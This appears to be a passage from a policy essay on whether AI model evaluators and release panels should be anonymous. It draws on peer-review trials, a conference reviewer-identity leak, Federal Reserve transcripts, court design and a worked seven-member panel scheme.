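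A higher refusal rate matters more in a small field. Suppose a release panel needs a virologist and only three are suitable. If each independently has a 23% chance of declining, the chance that all three decline is about 1%. At 35%, it is about 4%. The risk would be much higher if all three had the same reason to decline, such as fear of one powerful developer.

The trials had conflicting results on whether signing makes reviewers more lenient. Hazelwood and Brigham's mock jurors judged more harshly when they were anonymous, which fits the psychiatry journal's result better than the *BMJ*'s. Neither journal checked whether the papers deserved publication, so the trials don't show whether any leniency improved reviews by softening unfair criticism or worsened them by suppressing fair criticism.

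Both trials revealed the reviewer to the author, who is in the same position as an AI developer whose model is under test. Developers already know the names of embedded evaluators, so the remaining question for these evaluators is what happens when the public learns their names too. A later *BMJ* trial comes closer to answering it. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, told some reviewers that readers might see their signed reviews online. Authors already knew the reviewers' names. Across 471 papers, this made no significant difference to review quality, but reviewers spent 25 minutes longer on average. More than half of the 1,039 people approached declined to take part.

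A medical reviewer seldom has much to fear or gain from one paper, so none of these trials could show whether anonymity protects someone who might lose their job over an unfavourable report.

### The leak at a leading AI conference

In November 2025, anonymity suddenly failed at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on machine learning. ICLR reviews papers through a website called OpenReview, where anyone can read the reviews but authors normally do not learn who wrote them. Many of the authors and reviewers work for AI companies or hope to.

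On 27 November, while authors and reviewers were still discussing papers for the 2026 conference, its organisers learned of a flaw in OpenReview's API. It let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. OpenReview fixed the flaw the same day, but people had already copied names and were sharing them. The flaw also affected other conferences that used OpenReview.

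The organisers reported attempts to intimidate and bribe reviewers. They warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked names would have their papers rejected and be banned from the conference for several years. They also restored the reviews and scores from before the discussion began, stopped reviewers from changing them, and gave every paper a new area chair. Restoring the scores undid any increases that reviewers had made under pressure, but also any that authors had earned by answering criticisms well. The new area chairs had to weigh those answers themselves.

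This is some of the most direct evidence for Zamir and Engel's argument that names make pressure possible. The stakes in any one case were far lower than in an AI release, since an author stood to gain a publication rather than billions of dollars, yet some people apparently still tried to influence reviewers as soon as they could identify them. But the leak also gave authors names they had no right to have, while a changed score could still help them. If the conference had always named its reviewers, they would have known the risk when they agreed to review, and the organisers might have set up ways to report threats. The leak is therefore stronger evidence against breaking a promise of anonymity than against naming reviewers from the start.

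The organisers could undo much of the damage because they had saved the earlier scores and could call on other area chairs. If AI evaluators' names leaked, their organisation might have nobody to replace them, and a company could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. The public has long known who its members are and how they vote, but until 1993 members could expect their discussions to remain private. Staff recorded the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

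Members speaking in the older transcripts did not expect outsiders to read their words, so *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) could compare how members spoke before and after the change. The paper covers meetings during Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006, and uses software that groups words into topics and measures how much each speaker says about each topic.

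The study compared newer members with more experienced ones, because a difference between the two periods could reflect a change in the economy rather than the effect of publicity. Newer members have more of their reputation still to build, so they should care more about how a transcript will look, whereas a change in the economy should affect what all members talk about.

Publicity seems to have made the newer members prepare better but also conform more. In the first part of a meeting, when members take turns describing the economy, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the second part, when the committee debates interest rates, they participated less and kept closer to the subjects that Greenspan raised.

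Hansen, McMahon and Prat then tried to work out which effect mattered more by measuring how far later speakers took up the topics that a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so they concluded that the benefit of preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. But they did not test whether the committee set better interest rates, and a well-prepared speech can shift a discussion in the wrong direction. The analysis also covers only one committee and one reform. If publicity changed experienced members' behaviour too, comparing them with newer ones would not capture the whole effect.

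A release panel that published its discussions might see the same split, with junior members reading the evaluation reports more carefully but being slower to challenge the chair. The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that delaying publication doesn't remove the pressure to conform, since members seem to have felt it even though they knew nobody outside would read their words for five years. That pressure depends on members caring how they will look later, which is more likely for an economist in mid-career than for an expert about to retire.

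### How closely these cases resemble AI evaluation

Only the audits, the journal trials and the conference leak concern hidden names. The names of the skating judges and central bankers were always public, and the reforms changed what people could learn about each judge's marks or each central banker's statements.

| Case | What the change hid or revealed | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
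| Figure skating | Each known judge's marks | A named release panel that votes in secret |
| Company audits | The partner's name, to the public | A tester at a named evaluating organisation |
| Journal trials of 1999 and 2000 | The reviewer's name, to the author | An outside tester whom the developer can identify |
| *BMJ* trial of 2010 | The reviewer's name and review, to the public | An embedded evaluator named in a published report |
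| Conference leak | The reviewer's name, without permission | A leak of panel members' names before a decision |
| Federal Reserve | Each known member's statements | A named release panel that publishes its discussions |

Auditors are the closest match for evaluators, because they investigate and write reports instead of simply voting, and they deal repeatedly with clients they depend on for future work. The client always knows who the audit partner is, so both audit reforms changed only what outsiders could learn. Their results therefore provide some evidence about whether public names make an evaluator more careful, but almost none about whether hiding the names would protect an evaluator from the developer. The 2010 *BMJ* trial tested a similar question with a better design, but on people with much less at stake.

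The conference leak is more relevant to an outside release panel whose members the developer does not know, because the people being judged suddenly learned who their judges were. Skating and the Federal Reserve are more useful for a panel that has decided to publish its members' names and must choose whether to publish their votes and discussions too. Skating's secret marks were meant to stop deals between judges who already knew one another, as members of an AI release panel probably would.

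## Arrangements between full secrecy and full disclosure

Developers, angry strangers and appointing authorities put different kinds of pressure on evaluators and panel members. Several forms of partial anonymity block some of these pressures while keeping some accountability, and an institution can combine most of these arrangements.

### Six partial designs

With a sealed register, an overseer holds the names and interests of evaluators or panel members and keeps them from the developer and the public, so that neither can single anyone out. The overseer can check shareholdings and job offers before work starts, and can dismiss anyone who lied. But nobody outside can spot a tie that the overseer missed, follow a member's record or notice a resignation. Members also have no anonymity from the overseer, so the register should be held by a body that does not appoint them and has no stake in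 their decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation, which could hold the register. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, as Kalkar and colleagues report. If a state office held individual names too, it would need an exemption from public-records law, since activists used a records request to learn who sat on the University of Washington's committee.

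Delayed disclosure keeps members' names secret until a set date. It protects a pending decision but not the members' later careers, and suspicion can build up in the meantime, as it did around the World Health Organization's flu committee. Members who know from the start that their names will come out have a reason to take care, and outsiders can eventually judge their record. The date matters most if the developer is temporarily barred from hiring members. Journalists can watch for job offers if the names come out before the ban ends, but if they come out afterwards, the developer may already have hired someone before outsiders knew to look.

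With a public roster and a secret draw, everyone knows who might serve on a panel but not who does. Outsiders can check all 60 experts on a roster for competence and ties, though they cannot tell whose ties mattered in a given decision. A developer trying to win over four members of a seven-person panel would have to approach about 34 people on the roster to expect to reach that many. If each had a one-in-ten chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be under 3%. Legal favours are harder to stop, because a developer could offer research grants or consulting work to the whole field and reach the panel without knowing who was on it.

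Publishing reasons without their authors' names still lets others criticise the argument. In American public procurement, losing bidders are entitled to learn how officials evaluated their offers and why another bidder won. Zamir and Engel suggest that the government could still explain this while hiding the officials' names from people who might bribe them. They also cite studies in which students who marked one another's work anonymously gave fewer inflated marks and made more critical comments. Evaluators with friends at a developer may feel a similar reluctance to criticise. Leaving reasons unsigned helps these evaluators only if nobody can recognise them from the content, and it does not protect the organisation that publishes the reasons.

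The reverse arrangement names the members but keeps their votes secret. The public can check who is on the panel. The developer knows whom to try to influence, but it cannot confirm that a favour changed a vote, because a member could accept the favour and vote the other way. Members must also hide their votes from each other, or a colleague could report how someone voted. Even then, a unanimous result reveals every vote. No member can build a record of good judgement, and figure skating's experience suggests that some may follow their own biases when nobody can trace a vote to them.

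An organisation can also name only the person who leads an evaluation, much as American accounting firms name the partner in charge of an audit. The lead can answer questions about the work while junior staff remain anonymous to the public. Zamir and Engel note that some people refuse roles that bring publicity while others seek them, so this arrangement may attract both. But it also concentrates pressure on the lead, who could soften the team's findings. Staff would need a way to record disagreement, for instance with the overseer.

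### Publishing backgrounds as totals

An evaluating organisation can tell readers something about an unnamed team by describing its members collectively. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of facts to accompany every AI evaluation. An audit card would cover six subjects:

- who the evaluators are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
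- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work.

It would also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations.

Under the first heading, evaluators would report their expertise and background, including their track record. Some evaluators worry about privacy, so Staufer and colleagues say the background information can be anonymised and aggregated. A team of six might report that two members had worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, three had doctorates in biology and none held shares in an AI company.

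Separate totals reveal less than a profile of each person. A reader cannot tell from those figures whether either of the former developer employees is a biologist, whereas the description "a biologist who left OpenAI in 2025" might fit only one person in the field. But totals conceal individual details only if the team has several members. METR sent a single employee to Anthropic for its March 2026 pilot, so any totals would have described that one person. Totals also hide how much influence each member had. If one of six evaluators is discussing a job with the developer, readers will want to know whether that person wrote the conclusions or only proofread the report.

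Even this much would improve on common practice. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Only three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people recruited as a human baseline for the tests, not the evaluators. The researchers scored each report on how much it disclosed, so a low score does not mean that the evaluation was poor.

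The omissions may not be deliberate secrecy. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said authors ran short of time, or thought the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. Others said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation. That works for insiders who already know which team did what, but it gives the public no way to judge evaluators. The researchers acknowledge that readers would struggle to verify the information on a card. A sealed register would help with this, because the overseer could compare the totals with the names.

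### Counting conflicts without saying whose they are

Publishing totals might also change how panel members behave. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a panel whose members have ties that favour one conclusion, such as consulting work for a company. In the model, the members and their reports are public, and only which member has which tie can be secret.

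Applied to an AI release, their procedure would run as follows:

1. An auditor who knows every member's ties commits to a disclosure rule. It can publish nothing about them, publish each member's ties by name, or publish only how many members lean each way.
2. Each member files a sealed, signed report saying that the model is safe or dangerous. Members do not confer, do not know the count and cannot change their reports.
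3. Once all the reports are locked, the auditor publishes what the rule requires.
4. The truth about the model later emerges, and the public revises its opinion of each member's ability.

The model assumes that each member is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others. Each receives evidence that is right more often than not, but does not know whether their own ability is high or low. They all want a reputation for ability, but they lose something, such as a client's goodwill, if they report against their lean. A member has a choice to make only when the evidence conflicts with the lean, and then follows the evidence only if the expected gain in reputation exceeds the loss.

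Suppose a panel has seven members whose evidence is right 70% of the time, and they follow it in one conflict out of five. Before the reports, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Three members then report that it is safe and four that it is dangerous.

| What the auditor publishes | Reader's estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing about ties | 54% |
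| Four members lean towards "safe" | 70% |
| Three members lean towards "safe" | 52% |

In the second row, four members had a reason to say "safe" and only three did, so at least one must have gone against their interests, which is strong evidence. In the third row, everyone may have just reported their lean. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for a given level of honesty, a reader who knew each member's ties would learn no more about the model than one who knew only the count, so the 70% would not change.

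The three rules, however, give members different reasons to be honest. If readers know that a member has consulted for the developer, they will partly excuse a wrong "safe" report as what anyone in that position would have said, so the member risks less by favoring the developer. If readers know nothing about members' ties, they won't make that excuse. If they know how many members have ties but not which ones, they use the whole pattern of reports to work out who probably followed the evidence.

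For very large panels, the reputational reward for following the evidence is in the ratio 1:4:5 under named ties, secrecy and the count. The ratio describes a panel where hardly anyone yet reports against their lean, and it shows how quickly the reward grows as members start to do so. In smaller panels the count is less effective. Its strength relative to secrecy, for N members, is

g = 5/4 − 5/(2N) + (N + 5) / (N × 2ᴺ⁺¹)

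For seven members this comes to 1.25 − 0.357 + 0.007, or about 0.90. On the same scale as the 1:4:5 ratio, the results are:

| Panel size | Ties named | Ties secret | Only the count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |

For a panel of seven, publishing the count gives members a much stronger incentive than naming everyone's ties and a slightly weaker one than secrecy, while telling readers more than secrecy does. Its incentive becomes stronger than secrecy's only at ten members, and then barely. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, under some conditions, members follow unwelcome evidence only if the auditor publishes the count. The proof covers only panels of ten or more, and even on those panels every member could still report their lean.

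They also consider what happens if the truth never emerges. This could easily be the case for AI, since nobody may ever find out whether a model that a panel blocked would have caused harm. Near the same starting point, named ties and secrecy then give members no incentive to follow the evidence. The count still gives them some, because readers can check each member's report against the others. For seven members, their formula gives an incentive about 47% as strong as the one secrecy provides when the truth does come out.

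The greatest obstacle to using this procedure in AI is that the ties have to be secret to begin with. Joe Bak-Coleman traced many evaluators' links to developers from public biographies, and an auditor cannot hide ties that are already public. Lukyanov and Salakhov accept this, and do not claim that any institution uses their procedure. Ties in AI may also lean mostly one way. If all seven members lean towards the developer, the count reveals everyone's position, just as a unanimous vote would. The procedure suits moderate ties, such as a consulting job that ended years ago, but a member with shares in the developer should not be on the panel.

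### The judicial trilemma and a panel with renewable terms

The auditor in that model has no power over the members' careers, but whoever appoints a release panel often does. In 2017 the scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack called the resulting problem for international courts a "judicial trilemma". They argued that a court can maximise at most two of three values: judges' independence, their accountability, and transparency about how each judge voted. They drew on interviews with 19 current and former judges.

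Accountability here has a narrow meaning, based on judges' terms of office. *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (Hillman, 2017) explains that Dunoff and Pollack treat judges as highly accountable if they serve short terms and need reappointment, and as barely accountable if they serve a single fixed term, in practice nine years. A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how the judge voted and controls whether the judge stays in office, so a court can protect its judges by removing either condition.

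The European Union's Court of Justice keeps individual votes secret. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms, but it publishes one judgment without dissents and does not disclose how many judges disagreed. The European Court of Human Rights instead rules out reappointment, so its judges serve a single term and can publish signed dissents. At the International Court of Justice, judges sign their opinions and can seek another term, so under Dunoff and Pollack's theory the court gives up some independence. They claim only that this design creates a threat, not that the judges are biased.

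Secret votes may not be enough to protect members when a government knows who heard a case. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body. It objected to rulings he had helped make, and did not need a record of his individual votes to do so.

Suppose a minister appoints seven people to a release panel for renewable three-year terms. The minister wants a domestic developer's model on the market, but the panel votes five to two against releasing it.

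- If the votes are public, the minister can replace the five who refused and keep the other two.
- If only the 5–2 result is public, each member has a 71% chance of having voted to refuse. The minister can replace the whole panel, but would lose two allies and make the motive obvious.
- If the votes are public but nobody can serve again, the minister has no reappointment to withhold. The public can see who voted for what, but cannot get a bad member replaced until the term ends.

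Hiding the members' names from the public would not help in any of these cases, because the minister appointed them and knows who they are. In the first case it would make matters worse, because journalists would notice if five named members lost their posts after an unwelcome vote, but perhaps nobody would notice if the members were anonymous.

Scholars who replied to Dunoff and Pollack questioned parts of this scheme. *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* (2017) suggests that shorter terms might sometimes increase independence and longer ones reduce it, for example if a government waits for a short term to run out but forces out a judge who would otherwise stay for years. de Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, reports Gleider Hernández's view that the triangle needs a fourth corner, the collective authority of the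 institution. A developer may give more weight to a release panel's joint opinion than to separate opinions published by seven members.

The trilemma is also less strict for a release panel if accountability means more than reappointment. Members who serve a single term can still be required to give reasons and declare their interests, and can still be removed for misconduct. The EU court's founders rejected a Dutch proposal to allow signed dissents, but they created a partial substitute in the advocate-general, a named official who publishes a non-binding opinion before the judges rule. Named evaluators could similarly publish their findings before a release panel decides, and the panel would have to explain any departure from them.

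### Protections that leave names public

Some protections make it harder to punish evaluators whose identities are public. They matter most for embedded evaluators, because anonymity cannot protect them from the developer.

They can also complement anonymity. The evaluator in the earlier example valued honest reporting at 50 and would lose 200 if identified. They would give in even with perfect secrecy, because punishment of their organisation would mean a further loss of 60. If secure funding and access cut that second loss to 10, the evaluator would give in only if the chance of identification exceeded 20%. If a ban on retaliation also halved the personal loss to 100, the threshold would rise to 40%. An embedded evaluator is certain to be identified, so the two losses together must fall below 50. Here they still add up to 110, and the evaluator would need considerably stronger protection.

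**Fixed terms** stop an appointing authority from threatening not to renew a member, as the minister's case shows. They don't stop a developer from influencing members with job offers, and the panel loses good members as well as bad ones when their terms end.

**Pooled funding** separates the payer from the evaluator. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body could choose and pay the evaluators, so developers would be unable to shop around for a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues treat this separation as a central problem in designing independent evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But whoever distributes the money would gain influence, and pooled funding would not force developers to give evaluators access.

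**Access and publication rights** fill part of that gap. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. Developers should also publish a plan for acting on the evaluator's recommendations and report their progress. An evaluator with a continuing right of access has less to fear from writing an unfavourable report than one who hopes to be invited back. METR's agreement with Anthropic already limits redactions, but Anthropic entered into it voluntarily.

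**Legal protection** can shield evaluators from lawsuits over honest work. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. The condition matters because an evaluator who could never be sued would have less reason to be careful.

**Bans on retaliation**, which the AI Evaluator Forum wants, are hard to enforce because a developer can always say that it chose another evaluator for its expertise or lower cost. A ban is easier to enforce when the developer has to end an existing arrangement, because the developer can then be required to justify the decision.

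**Limits on later employment** give evaluators less reason to please a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people cannot move directly from a developer to auditing or back. These periods, like those meant to protect trade secrets, shrink an already small pool of experts. Someone who hopes to join a frontier developer in two years may turn down an evaluation job that would delay that move by another two, unless the overseer pays them to wait.

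None of these measures would stop a stranger from threatening an evaluator at home, but unlike secrecy, they let the public check the evaluator's interests and record.

### A worked design for a seven-member panel

Suppose that a government wants an outside panel to decide whether developers may release their most capable models. It could combine the partial designs in this way:

1. **Roster.** An independent overseer publishes a roster of 60 experts with their careers and financial interests. Each serves one four-year term, paid from a levy on all developers.
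2. **Exclusions.** For each model, the overseer removes anyone with a stake in the developer or a rival, and anyone who has worked for the developer. Suppose that 12 people drop out and 48 remain, with 16 each in biology, computer security and model behaviour.
3. **Draw.** The overseer secretly draws two people from each field and a seventh from everyone left. Each of the 48 has a 14.6% chance of serving. No field should be much smaller, because drawing two people from a field of three would give each of them at least a two-in-three chance.
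4. **Challenges.** A lawyer for the developer and an advocate for the public question the members in writing, by number, and can ask the overseer to replace someone for bias.
5. **Evidence.** Evaluators submit a report under the name of their lead. The panel sends questions through the overseer's staff, so the developer never deals with a member.
6. **First opinions.** Each member files a sealed assessment before any discussion. If a name leaks and someone puts pressure on that member, the overseer can compare the assessment with the member's later position.
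7. **Decision.** The panel votes by secret ballot, with four votes enough for approval. It announces only the outcome and its reasons. The statement always includes the best arguments against the decision, so that their presence does not reveal a dissent.
8. **Ties.** After the vote, the overseer publishes how many of the seven have ever worked for another frontier developer.
9. **Names.** The overseer publishes each member's name and the decisions they took part in one year after they leave the roster. Developers may not hire them for two years after they leave. A member who faces a specific threat can ask to remain anonymous.

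The draw needs a safeguard against an overseer who wants to choose the panel. Before each draw, the overseer could pick a long secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. A computer would then combine the number with the result of a public lottery to select the members. When the overseer published the names, it would also reveal the number, so anyone could repeat the draw. Publishing a fingerprint of the list of names would not keep them secret, because sixty people can form only about 386 million panels of seven, and a computer could test them all.

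Publishing the number of members with ties is fairly safe in an ordinary case. Suppose that 21 of the 48 eligible experts, seven in each field, have worked for another frontier developer. If the overseer reports that three of the seven panel members have such ties, each of the 21 has a 14.3% chance of being on the panel, and each of the others has a 14.8% chance. Both are close to the 14.6% chance that each expert had before the count was published. If all seven members have such ties, the chance for each of the 21 rises to 33%. The count helps readers interpret the decision, but it does not create Lukyanov and Salakhov's incentive, which depends on the public knowing who wrote each report.

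The design protects individual decisions better than the roster over time. If the same 48 people are eligible for six draws, each has about a 61% chance of serving at least once. A developer that releases several models a year would therefore have good reason to be generous to everyone on the roster. The overseer would have to publish changes in members' interests every year and forbid developers to give paid work to anyone on the roster.

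Personal accountability also comes late. A member who approves a model in the first month of a four-year term will not be publicly named for almost five years, when the model will probably be obsolete. If the model caused a disaster before then, an inquiry could open the sealed assessments and question the members privately. There may also not be 60 suitable people, because much of the field has worked for the developers. The overseer would probably have to recruit retired researchers and scientists from neighbouring fields, who would need more help with the evidence.

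The table compares the designs. "Yes" in the first four columns means that a design gives substantial protection from that source of pressure.

| Design | Developer's pressure on individuals | Developer's pressure on their employer | Threats from strangers | Pressure from the appointing authority | Can the public check ties? | Do individuals gain a public record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed register | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, only the overseer can | No |
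| Delayed disclosure | Until names come out | No | Until names come out | No | Late | Late |
| Public roster, secret draw | Mostly | No | Partly | Only if the authority does not see the draw | For the roster as a whole | No |
| Published reasons, unnamed authors | Unless the content identifies them | No | Unless the content identifies them | No | No | No |
| Named members, secret votes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Only as a group |
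| Named lead, unnamed staff | For staff the developer does not know | No | For staff | No | For the lead | For the lead |
| Single fixed terms, names public | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled funding and guaranteed access, names public | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliation bans and job limits, names public | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seven-member panel described above | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Roster at once, members late | Late |
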